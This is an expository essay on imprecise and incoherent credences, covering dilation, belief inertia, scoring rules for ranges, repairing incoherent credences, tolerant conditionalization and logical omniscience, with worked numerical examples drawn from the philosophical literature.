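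Keeping a credence of 1/2 in heads also has a strange result. Once "X" shows, the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so an agent who stays at 1/2 for heads must also adopt 1/2 for X. The same happens if "not-X" shows. Just looking at the coin would thus give the agent an exact credence in a proposition they know nothing about. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that the discomfort really comes from learning an "if and only if" statement, which is unintuitive even with precise credences. For instance, someone with credence 0.9 in X must raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9 on seeing "X".

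### Paying to stay ignorant

Dilation can also cost money. Suppose a ticket costs $0.40 and pays $1 if White's coin landed heads. Before looking at the label, the agent values the purchase at $0.50 − $0.40 = $0.10. After looking, its expected value ranges from −$0.40 to $0.60, so an agent who follows maximin expected utility refuses the ticket. If she foresees this, she expects to gain $0.10 if she doesn't look and nothing if she does. She would therefore pay up to $0.10 to avoid looking.

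An agent with precise credences never does this, according to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Information is free in Good's sense if getting it leaves the agent's options and the utilities of their outcomes unchanged. (The name of the murderer in a detective novel isn't free, because knowing it spoils the book.) If an agent conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility, choosing after receiving free information has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. It has a higher one if the information might change the choice:

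Σₖ p(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a given Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ p(Eₖ) × EU(a given Eₖ)

The Eₖ are the pieces of evidence the agent might learn, and a ranges over its options. The agent picks the best option for each piece of evidence on the left, but has to pick one option for all of them on the right. An average of maximums is never below the maximum of the averages.

For White's coin, there are four ways of using the label, and their expected values in dollars depend on the credence in X:

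| Policy | X at 0.1 | X at 0.5 | X at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whichever label shows | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy only if "X" shows | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Buy only if "not-X" shows | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with a precise credence of 0.9 in X would look and buy only if "X" showed, which is worth $0.25 instead of $0.10. Each member of the imprecise agent's committee would be at least as happy to look as not, if it alone made the later choice. But the committee will choose by maximin and refuse the ticket, so all the members agree that it is better not to look. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. He would prefer to stay on board untied, but he knows he won't control what he does when he hears the sirens.

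Bradley and Steele start from three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise credences can be rational, and every plausible decision theory for such credences permits paying to avoid free evidence. They replace the first with the weaker principle that avoiding free evidence must never be the only permissible choice. Maximality satisfies this principle, but maximin violates it.

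Bradley and Steele's proof adapts maximality to agents who can't predict their later choices. After looking at the coin, an agent who follows maximality may either buy or refuse the ticket, so any of the four policies might result. Under a distribution in the agent's set that gives X a probability of 0.9, looking is therefore worth between −$0.15 and $0.25, while paying one cent not to look is worth $0.09. In the adapted rule, one option beats another under a distribution only if its worst possible value exceeds the other's best. Neither option beats the other under this distribution, so the agent may either look or pay not to.

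In general, maximality permits whatever a given member would choose after each piece of evidence. By Good's theorem, the best possible value of learning under that member's distribution is therefore at least the value of not learning. So declining free evidence never beats accepting it. The same holds for E-admissibility.

This guarantee is limited. The rule still permits an agent to pay a cent to stay ignorant, and the guarantee depends on a very permissive way of comparing uncertain options. Bradley and Steele reply that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better. If such a rule ranks every pair of options, as maximin does, it must violate independence, a close relative of Savage's axiom about outcomes that two options share. They argue that such violations sometimes require an agent to pay to avoid information.

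A resolute maximin agent could avoid the cost by planning to buy the ticket whichever label she sees, a plan worth $0.10 under every distribution. But she would have to carry out the plan after looking, when refusing would be the maximin choice. Elga rejected this kind of commitment in Sally's case.

### Belief inertia

Some imprecise credences never narrow, however much evidence the agent collects. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin near a factory that makes only two types, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Suppose the finder has no idea how likely the coin is to be the heads-biased type, so their credence that it is ranges from 0 to 1.

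Ten tosses all land heads. This result is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely if the coin is biased towards heads. A member of the credal set who began with credence h in that hypothesis now has credence

59,049h / (59,049h + 1 − h)

A member who began at 0.5 has reached about 0.99998, but those who began at 0 or 1 are still there. The formula is continuous in h, so every credence in between also belongs to some member. For instance, the member now at 0.5 began at 1/59,050. The agent's range is still 0 to 1, and another thousand heads wouldn't change it. The same argument works for any evidence possible under both hypotheses.

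Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to a 1980 book by Levi. Removing only the credences of exactly 0 and 1 from the set doesn't solve it, because the remaining credences still come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 after conditionalizing.

One remedy is to rule out such wide ranges at the start. Rinard argues that a credence from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief, or at least that we never need it to model anyone's beliefs. Walley thought it an appropriate but trivial model of complete ignorance, and observed that ranges only slightly narrower can lead to reasonable conclusions. The ten heads have very different effects depending on where the range begins and ends:

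| Range before the tosses | Range after ten heads |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.998 to almost 1 |
| 0.00001 to 0.99999 | 0.37 to almost 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The drawback is that the agent must choose limits that its evidence doesn't supply, and these limits determine how quickly it learns. This is especially awkward for those who think the credal set must contain every distribution the evidence doesn't exclude. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart use inertia to argue against that view. Not every defender of imprecision faces this difficulty. An agent whose credence in toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8 can learn from further items in the ordinary way.

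Another remedy, inspired by work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, changes the updating rule. The agent drops members that assigned an extremely low probability to what happened, and conditionalizes the rest. Suppose it drops any member whose probability for the ten heads was less than 1% of the highest that any member assigned. This removes every member that started below about 0.00998, and after conditionalizing, the rest range from 0.998 to 1.

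The agent no longer has to exclude any opinion in advance, but it now needs a cut-off, and 1% is as arbitrary as the limits of a range. It also discards opinions that the evidence counts against but does not refute. Moreover, the result can depend on how the agent divides up its evidence, which is not true of ordinary conditionalization. On any single toss, even the member most confident of a bias towards tails gives heads a probability of 0.25, a third of the highest probability any member gives. An agent that applied the cut-off to each toss separately would therefore never drop a member. To drop any, it would need to keep a record of how well each member had predicted all the tosses.

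Neither remedy prevents dilation. If the agent's credence in White's proposition runs from 0.01 to 0.99, its credence in heads still widens to that range. The cut-off makes no difference, because every member assigned probability 1/2 to the label that came up.

### Scoring a range

The accuracy argument for coherence relies on scoring exact credences, so defenders of imprecision need a way to score ranges if they want to use it. The question also matters in practice to forecasters. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who, with limited data, puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Scoring rules designed for single numbers cannot account for this extra uncertainty.

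The accuracy argument usually relies on strictly proper scoring rules, on which anyone with a precise credence expects the lowest penalty from reporting it. The Brier score is strictly proper because someone who has credence p and forecasts q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p and at no other value.

In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule whose penalties are real numbers is strictly proper for imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version, which shows that six conditions are inconsistent. Three are familiar from Joyce's list: inaccuracy depends only on the belief state and the truth (extensionality), changes continuously (continuity) and is a single non-negative number (quantifiability). The other three are:

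- **Imprecision:** rational belief states include ranges as well as single numbers.
- **Admissibility:** if an agent's perspective counts a state as rational, it also counts as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- **Strict immodesty:** when only accuracy matters, a rational agent's perspective counts no state as rational except the agent's own.

These requirements conflict when every range is a rational state. Admissibility and strict immodesty together imply that no state is at least as accurate as a different one both when the proposition is true and when it is false. If two different states had the same penalty when the proposition is true, the one with the lower penalty when it is false (or either, if they tied) would be at least as accurate as the other in both cases. So no two states can have the same penalty when the proposition is true.

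An agent could move gradually from the range 0.2–0.4 to the range 0.6–0.8 by either of two routes. It could raise the upper end to 0.8 and then the lower end to 0.6. Or it could narrow the range to exactly 0.4, move that single credence up to 0.6, and then widen the range upwards to 0.8. The routes share only their first and last states. But the penalty changes continuously, so on each route it passes through every value between the starting and finishing penalties. Some state on one route therefore has the same penalty as a different state on the other. The conflict arises because a range has two ends that can vary, while a penalty is a single number.

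### Whether accuracy can favour imprecision

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield published a simple version of the result in 2017 and concluded that an interest in accuracy alone can't require imprecise credences. She compares a coin known to be fair with a mystery coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Everyone agrees that a credence of 0.5 in heads is rational for the fair coin, but according to the usual defence of imprecision, the mystery coin requires a range of credences.

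Suppose we score precise credences by the Brier penalty and give a range any pair of penalties we like, one for heads and one for tails. Some precise credence may have a lower penalty than the range whether the coin lands heads or tails, so accuracy counts against the range. Some precise credence may have exactly the same penalties as the range, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the range. Otherwise, the range has a lower penalty than some precise credence either way, and accuracy counts against that credence even for an agent who knows the coin's chance. This last result is unacceptable if accuracy must not count against rational credences for known chances. Schoenfield infers that if thin evidence does call for imprecise credences, rationality requires more than the pursuit of accuracy.

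Joyce wants to defend both imprecision and the accuracy argument, and he responds to the impossibility result by relaxing quantifiability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up strict immodesty instead. If Jules has credence 0.9 in rain and Jim has 0.901, strict immodesty requires each to regard the other's credence as irrational, which seems too demanding. Switching to ranges doesn't help, because Jules at 0.85 to 0.95 would still have to regard Jim's range of 0.8499 to 0.95 as irrational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep the weaker condition that a rational agent must count its own belief state among the rational ones, and they characterize all the measures of inaccuracy that satisfy it.

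This restores consistency, but it provides no accuracy-based reason to favour ranges over precise credences. For example, a measure that scored every range by its midpoint would satisfy the weaker condition, and it would always give a credence of 0.1 to 0.8 the same accuracy score as a credence of 0.45.

In a more ambitious reply, Konek proposes scores that average two kinds of error: judging a bet desirable when it isn't, and failing to judge it desirable when it is. He hopes to show that for every coherent imprecise state, there is a score of this kind on which no state dominates it and every other undominated state is also coherent.

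A simplified score illustrates the idea. Let the agent consider buying and selling $1 tickets at every price from 0 to 1. It judges buying desirable below the lower end of its range, l, and selling desirable above the upper end, u. If w is the weight on false judgments and 1 − w the weight on missed opportunities, the penalties are

if true: w(1 − u)² + (1 − w)(1 − l)²

if false: wl² + (1 − w)u²

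For a precise credence, l and u are equal and these are the Brier penalties whatever the weights. For a range, the weights matter a great deal. The stranger's bag gives these penalties, depending on whether the next item is toothpaste:

| Credence in toothpaste | Equal weights: true, false | False judgments weighted six times as heavily: true, false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.425, 0.325 | 0.15, 0.10 |
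| 0.4 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.16 |

With equal weights, the precise credence is more accurate in both cases. With weights of six to one, the range is more accurate in both, and nothing dominates it. An agent who cares more about avoiding false judgments than about missing true ones can therefore have an accuracy-based reason to be imprecise. No single score makes every range acceptable, so the impossibility result still holds.

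The reply faces the problem that Schoenfield identified. With the six-to-one weights, the range 0.1 to 0.8 also does better than a credence of 0.5 that a coin known to be fair will land heads. That credence scores 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If false judgments were all that counted, a range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score on every proposition. To keep precise credences for known chances, an agent must use different weights for different propositions, and would need a reason to be more cautious about the bag than about the coin. The obvious reason is that there is less evidence about the bag, but this is the same argument for imprecision that the appeal to accuracy was supposed to support.

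The difficulty may also depend on what a credal set represents. Levinstein suggests that it arises if the agent's credence is definitely imprecise, but not if it is indeterminate which precise credence the agent has. On the second reading, which Roberts develops, each admissible precise credence can have an ordinary Brier penalty, and it is indeterminate how accurate the agent is.

Even without a score for ranges, an observer may be able to discover an agent's range by scoring single numbers. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues asked which forecasts an imprecise agent may give under a strictly proper penalty. E-admissibility permits exactly the probabilities in the agent's credal set. For a coin from the factory that makes only two types, an agent whose set contains only the chances 0.25 and 0.75 may forecast either number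 and no other. Maximality also permits every number between them.

A maximin agent forecasts 0.5 under the Brier penalty because the penalty is then the same whether or not the coin lands heads. Under another strictly proper penalty that Schervish and colleagues describe, it would forecast about 0.58, so an observer can learn little about its credal set from its forecast. Even if the agent uses E-admissibility, the observer learns only one member of the set from one forecast. To learn the rest, the observer needs the agent to list every forecast it considers permissible, but a penalty on a single forecast gives the agent no incentive to list them all.

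## How an agent with incoherent credences can choose and update

A credal set always contains at least one probability distribution that an agent can use to calculate expected utilities. No single distribution includes all of an agent's incoherent credences, so an agent who uses them in the expected utility formula can get several different values for the same option.

Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H has to choose between two options. F is worth 6 if H is true and nothing otherwise, and G is worth 10 if H is false and nothing otherwise.

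| Credences the agent uses | Value of F | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| Only its credence in H, so that not-H gets 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Only its credence in not-H, so that H gets 0.7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Each outcome weighted by its own credence | 3 | 3 |

The agent can justify choosing G, choosing F or being indifferent, depending on which of its credences it uses. Weighting each outcome by the agent's credence in it misjudges options whose value is certain, although it looks like the fairest method. Suppose a third option is worth 3.6 whatever happens. If the agent treats this as a single case, of which it is certain, it values the option at 3.6, more than either F or G. If it treats H and not-H as separate cases, it values the option at 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 2.88, less than either.

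### Adding up by levels

Pruss (2019), in *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, gives a more extreme example. Someone has credence 0.01 in heads and 0.01 in tails, but is certain that the coin will land heads or tails. They value a guaranteed $100 at $100. A gamble that pays $99 on heads and $101 on tails is almost the same as a guaranteed $100, but its value under the usual expected utility sum is $2 (Pruss's post has $1, an arithmetic error). The total can change again if the person splits the cases further by something irrelevant, such as whether it will rain.

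Pruss's alternative is to go through the possible payoffs from the bottom up and weight each additional dollar by the credence that the option will pay at least that much. For an option U that can't lose money, and an agent whose credence function is c, the value is:

V(U) = ∫₀^∞ c(U > y) dy

The first $99 of the gamble is certain, and the other $2 is paid only on tails, so the gamble is worth 99 + 0.01 × 2 = $99.02. If the payoffs of two options never differ by more than some amount, their values on this method don't either. In the original choice, F and G are still worth 3 each, but the sure 3.6 is worth 3.6 however the agent describes it.

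The method requires credences to be monotone, which means that the agent is never more confident of a proposition than of something it implies. It therefore doesn't help the friend with credence 0.6 that the Mars rover will land and 0.4 that it will launch. According to Pruss, who developed the approach in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021), agents who meet this condition and maximize the new value are safe from Dutch books, even if their credences aren't additive. The method also needs more credences than the usual sum does. To evaluate every possible bet on one roll of a die, an agent needs a credence in each of the 64 sets of faces.

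Pruss describes the method as harm reduction, and the agent can still do badly over a series of choices. Suppose it is offered either a ticket that pays $1 if H is true or 51 cents, and takes the cash. It is then unexpectedly offered either a ticket that pays $1 if H is false or 31 cents, and takes the cash again. It has 82 cents, but the two tickets together would have paid exactly $1. Pruss (2020) points out that an agent who knows which choices are coming can avoid such results by evaluating whole sequences and keeping to the best one. He regards the remaining cases, in which the agent doesn't know, as rather contrived, but people often get offers they didn't expect.

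### Repairing the credences first

A reader of Pruss's 2019 post asked whether someone who knows their credences are inconsistent would do better to reconcile them than to calculate with them. Pruss agreed, but asked what people should do if they don't know their credences are inconsistent.

An agent who does know can replace its credences with the nearest coherent ones and then maximize expected utility as usual. By Euclidean distance, the nearest pair to 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.6 and 0.4, which makes F worth 3.6 and G worth 4. The agent should therefore choose G. But there are other ways to measure which pair is nearest. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares squared Euclidean distance with a measure from information theory called generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a list of m hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, they lead to two simple formulas:

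squared distance: new credence = old credence + (1 − sum of old credences) / m

Kullback-Leibler: new credence = old credence / sum of old credences

The first formula adds the same amount to every credence, and the second rescales them all in proportion. Rescaling 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.625 and 0.375, so F and G are both worth 3.75. The original tie remains because rescaling never changes which option has the higher weighted sum. By Manhattan distance, every coherent pair from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 is equally near the original credences, so the agent could choose either option. The advice to repair one's credences first is therefore incomplete without a method of repair.

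The methods can differ much more than this. In Pettigrew's example, Amira has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in a certain year and 0.1 that it won't. Adding the same amount to each gives 0.7 and 0.3, while rescaling gives about 0.83 and 0.17. Adding gives the less extreme result when the two credences sum to less than 1, and rescaling does when they sum to more.

Adding can also rule out a hypothesis that the agent considered possible. If its credences in three rival hypotheses are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, the formula would make the last one negative, so the nearest coherent credences are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Rescaling keeps positive credences above 0, but it also leaves a credence of 0 unchanged, even if the agent assigned it carelessly.

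Unless the agent knows, as Joshua does, which credence is wrong, the best reason to choose a particular repair is that it matches how the agent measures inaccuracy. Someone who accepts the Brier score therefore has a reason to use squared distance.

Repair is more complicated when the propositions overlap. The person described earlier has credence 1/3 in each of three hypotheses but 3/4 in "the second or the third". Rescaling the three separate credences would leave them unchanged, so the clash would remain. Choosing the coherent credences that minimize the total squared change adjusts all four slightly, to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 in the three hypotheses and 0.70 in "the second or the third".

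Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, applied this kind of repair to real estimates. They asked college undergraduates to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. Every student's estimates were incoherent, but the procedure found coherent probabilities close to them. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to panels of experts in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). Their method looks for the coherent probabilities closest, on average, to all the panel's estimates.

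This also avoids a difficulty with simple averaging, which requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) points out. The calculation can become very large, because a distribution over twenty yes-or-no variables covers more than a million cases. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) addresses this problem.

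When several people are incoherent, it can matter whether their credences are averaged before or after they are made coherent. Pettigrew's other expert, Benito, has credence 0.2 in the pandemic and 0.6 in its negation. Rescaling each expert's credences and then averaging gives the pandemic a probability of about 0.54, while averaging first gives 0.5. A 52-cent ticket that pays $1 if the pandemic happens is therefore a good buy only if the rescaling comes first. Pettigrew proves that the order makes no difference if people combine ordinary averages with the method that adds equal amounts, or geometric averages with rescaling. This narrows the options to these matching pairs, but one still needs an independent argument for a particular averaging method or distance measure.

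### Reading the credences as one-sided prices

An agent's numbers may look incoherent only because an observer has misunderstood them. Suppose the agent would pay at most 0.5 dollars for a $1 ticket on H and at most 0.3 dollars for one on not-H. These numbers are coherent lower probabilities, and they correspond to a credal set in which the probability of H runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

On this reading, F is worth between 3 and 4.2, and G between 3 and 5. F is better when the probability of H is above 0.625 and G is better when it is below, so E-admissibility permits both. Under maximin expected utility, F and G tie at 3, as they do under Pruss's method, and the agent would prefer a sure 3.6 to either. With these credences, the two methods agree about every option that has no negative payoffs, so adding up by levels amounts to choosing cautiously with an imprecise credence.

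If the numbers sum to more than 1, the agent may instead be reporting upper probabilities. Credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain would then mean that the probability of rain is between 0.70 and 0.75.

An observer can test this reading by offering to buy a ticket on H from the agent for 50 cents. If the agent refuses to sell for less than 70 cents, its credence is imprecise and needed no repair. If it sells, it treats 50 cents as a fair price for both buying and selling, and a bookmaker could still take 20 cents from it as before, even if we called its credences imprecise.

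The reading also fails when some credences are too low and others too high. An agent might have credences of 0.5 and 0.3 in one proposition and its negation, and 0.8 and 0.4 in another and its negation. No probability distribution has all four numbers as lower limits or all four as upper limits. Sometimes both readings are possible but incompatible. The friend with credence 0.4 in a launch and 0.6 in a landing could be giving lower limits, in which case the probability of a launch is at least 0.6, or upper limits, in which case it is at most 0.4, and we can't tell from his credences alone which he means.

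The evidence may not support a credal set even when the set fits the agent's credences. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair but has credence 0.5 in heads and 0.3 in tails has made a mistake about tails. If we read those numbers as lower bounds, giving heads a range from 0.5 to 0.7, we would wrongly treat the mistake as caution.

In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) has the agent give lower and upper probabilities and attach a confidence weight to each. These weighted probabilities represent the agent's belief as a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 rather than as a range with sharp ends. Nau uses this framework to reconcile incoherent judgments and to combine the opinions of experts.

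### Relying on the credences that fit together

An agent can also choose without fixing its incoherence, by using only credences that are coherent within the problem at hand. De Bona and Staffel describe Jane, whose credences are 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should sum to her credence in B, but they sum to 0.8. If someone offers Jane a ticket for 85 cents that pays $1 if B is true, she can still use her credences of 0.9 and 0.1, which are coherent with each other, and buy it.

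This is roughly how people manage with beliefs that clash somewhere, and it takes no effort until a clash affects a decision. But an agent may have more than one coherent group of credences to choose from. If Jane thinks of B as "A and B, or B but not A", she can use her two credences of 0.4, which are also coherent with each other. The ticket is then worth 80 cents, so she should refuse it. The advice works only if something about the problem, or about how she formed her opinions, singles out one group. Nothing does in the choice between F and G, where the credence in H favours G and the credence in not-H favours F.

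Choosing coherently within each problem also doesn't prevent losses across problems. A bookmaker could buy two $1 tickets from Jane for 40 cents each, one on "A and B" and one on "B but not A", and sell her a $1 ticket on B for 90 cents. Each price is reasonable by the credence she uses for it, but she loses 10 cents whatever happens.

### Finding out what an irrational agent believes

All these remedies require someone to know the agent's credences. The representation theorems of Ramsey and Savage assign credences only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Such agents already maximize expected utility, so they don't need the advice to do so. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth tries to solve this problem with much weaker axioms.

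Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities justify both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite. Many people nevertheless choose this way, and they seem to use their opinions about probability in doing so.

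Neth's method ignores complicated gambles like these and considers only simple bets, which give a better prize if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. If the agent would rather have the better prize depend on X than on Y, it considers X more likely than Y. Neth requires these preferences to meet five conditions:

- The agent prefers some outcome to another.
- Changing the two prizes doesn't change which event the agent would rather bet on.
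- The agent can rank all simple bets that have the same two prizes, and its ranking is transitive.
- The agent never prefers a bet to getting the better prize for certain, or getting the worse prize for certain to a bet.
- If the agent prefers betting on X to betting on Y, it still does when both bets also win on some further event that is incompatible with X and with Y.

Neth proves that an agent meets these conditions exactly when its comparisons of likelihood have the basic structure of probability. He then adds Savage's assumption that the agent can divide the possibilities very finely, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses. With this assumption, the comparisons determine a single probability distribution. Someone who is indifferent between betting on sunshine and betting on rain, and thinks that no other weather is possible, has credence 0.5 in each.

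The agent's other preferences can be irrational in any way. The agent may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or have no ranking of careers in medicine and rock music. Neth cites a 1998 study by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which most people chose a gamble with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 over one with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. For any amount, the gamble they turned down is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. An adviser could use Neth's method to find these people's credences and then explain their mistake. To advise them to maximize expected utility, the adviser would also need their utilities, which the method doesn't provide.

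Some of the conditions exclude people who plainly have credences. Someone who enjoys gambling might prefer a bet to simply receiving its better prize, and a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes would reveal nothing about their credences by betting. One can say that such people have credences that this method can't measure.

A more serious limit is that the method never ascribes incoherent credences. Suppose the agent with credences 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H is indifferent between betting on H and betting on a red ball from an urn in which 50 of the 100 balls are red. Neth's conditions then require it to be indifferent between betting on not-H and betting on a ball that isn't red, which also wins on 50 of the 100 balls. But this agent treats a bet on not-H like a bet on 30 balls, so it violates the last condition. Ellsberg's preferences violate it too. Neth sets aside these agents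 and those who can't say which of two events is more likely. He has extended the theory to people who choose badly, but not to people whose comparisons of likelihood are irregular. As Neth notes, a 2017 theorem by Edward Elliott gives "frequently irrational" agents credences that need not obey the probability axioms. An adviser would need a theorem of that kind for the agent choosing between F and G.

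### Planning how to update

Conditionalization assumes coherent credences. Suppose Jane has credence 0.9 in B, 0.4 in "A and B", and 0.4 in "not-A and B". If she learns that B is true and conditionalizes, she divides her credence in each conjunction by her credence in B. Her new credences in A and not-A are then 4/9 each, which add up to 8/9 instead of 1.

De Bona and Staffel propose tolerant conditionalization, which requires that an agent's plans for updating not increase the largest sure loss to which her present credences expose her, with the stake on each bet capped at $1. For Jane, that loss is 10 cents. Her nearest coherent credences by Manhattan distance keep B at 0.9 and raise the credences in its two parts by a total of 0.1. This increase can be divided between the parts in different ways, so the probability of A given B can be anywhere from 4/9 to 5/9. If she plans to adopt a credence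 in A within that range on learning B, and to give not-A the rest, her largest sure loss stays at 10 cents.

Clara has the same credences as Jane but plans to lower her credence in A to 0.3 if she learns B. A bookmaker can exploit this plan by selling her a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 40 cents and a ticket that pays 30 cents if B is false for 3 cents. If B is false, she gets 30 cents back and is down 13 cents. If B is true, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on A from her for 30 cents. She is again down 13 cents, because if A is true she wins $1 on her first ticket and owes $1 on the one she sold. She could already lose 10 cents, so the bookmaker can now take 23 cents in total.

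An agent who follows a plan that meets the standard becomes coherent when the evidence arrives. If the evidence is a tautology, which would not change a coherent agent's credences, an incoherent agent moves to the nearest coherent ones. The standard also fits the reading of incoherent numbers as one-sided limits. If an agent's credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses are all lower limits, or all upper limits, its plans meet the standard exactly when they result from conditionalizing some distribution within those limits. This agent needs to conditionalize only one such distribution, whereas an agent with a credal set would conditionalize all of them.

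De Bona and Staffel's standard distinguishes better plans from worse ones, however the agent arrives at them. They do not offer it as a procedure to follow. They also do not regard it as a requirement of rationality, because an agent may have better reasons to update in another way.

If incoherent agents use the ordinary formula instead, how incoherent they become can depend on what they happen to learn. Jane starts at a Manhattan distance of 0.10 from the nearest coherent credences. If she learns B, the formula gives her credences of 4/9 in A and 4/9 in not-A, and the distance grows to about 0.11. If she learns not-B, the formula makes her coherent.

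In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic bases his objection to comparing incoherent agents on a case of this kind. He imagines two people with opinions about a coin's chance of tails, θ. One spreads credence over the possible values of θ according to the function 1/(1 − θ), and the other according to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The area under a coherent person's curve would be 1. After a single toss, each person updates by multiplying the curve's height at each value of θ by the probability of the result given that value.

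| Area under the curve | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − θ) | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | about 3.14 | about 1.57 | about 1.57 |

Before the toss, the person with the infinite area under their curve is much further from coherence. This is still true if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, that person is perfectly coherent and the other isn't. Both updated in the same way, so Babic thinks the update shouldn't have changed which of them is more rational. Statisticians often start from curves like these when they have little information.

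Part of the result comes from Babic not rescaling the curves after the toss. Without rescaling, a coherent person who considered every value of θ equally likely would go from an area of 1 to an area of 0.5, whichever way the coin landed. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence that degrees of incoherence are supposed to measure. If both people rescaled, the one with the finite area would become coherent after either result, while the other could do so only after heads. He concludes that, for updating, it matters whether an agent's credences can be rescaled at all, not how far they are from coherence.

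De Bona and Staffel's standard avoids this kind of luck, because the sure loss that a plan adds is the same whatever the agent learns. An agent who follows a plan that adds none ends up coherent in every case. But the standard applies only to finite lists of propositions with credences between 0 and 1, so it gives no guidance to the person whose curve has an infinite area.

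## Agents who cannot work out every logical consequence

An agent with credences of 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H can find its mistake by adding two numbers. Other violations of the axioms take far more computation to find. The axioms require credence 1 in any proposition that is true in every possible case, which on the usual reading includes every truth of logic and mathematics. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

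*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent is never less confident of a proposition than of something that implies it. The agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent's credence in it must be 0. A credence of 0.1 is incoherent either way, although it seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. A bookmaker could exploit that credence with a single bet, but only by knowing the digit.

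Conditionalization doesn't help, because it is a rule for responding to new observations. Someone who works out a digit of π changes their credences by thinking, without observing anything new.

Theories that assume logical omniscience also fail to give limited agents advice they can follow. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) describes a choice between a certain 0.6 and an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to value the digit option at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

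Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cautions that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we do not directly observe that people lack credence 1 in some necessary truths. We do observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of π, miscounting their change and making stupid moves at chess, and a defender of logical omniscience still has to explain this behaviour.

### Hacking and Garber

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that credences must respect a logical fact only once the agent knows it. On this view, accepting a set of bets shows that an agent is irrational only if the set loses overall in every case the agent can't yet rule out. An agent who hasn't yet calculated a digit can therefore rationally have credence 0.1 that it is a 7 and 0.9 that it isn't.

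In 1983, Daniel Garber treated "A implies B" as a further proposition that an agent can be uncertain about. This explains how a theory can gain support when someone shows that it implies a fact everyone already knew. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a theory. The agent gives the implication a 40% chance of holding if the theory is true and a 10% chance if the theory is false. On learning that the implication holds, the agent raises its credence in the theory to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8.

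Garber's agent must still recognize every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Checking a formula with 100 variables case by case would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the agent's abilities far exceed a human's. Hacking's requirement is too weak, because it permits a credence of either 0.1 or 0.9 that the digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms until someone proves an implication doesn't determine what the credences should be before the proof.

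### Credences as market prices

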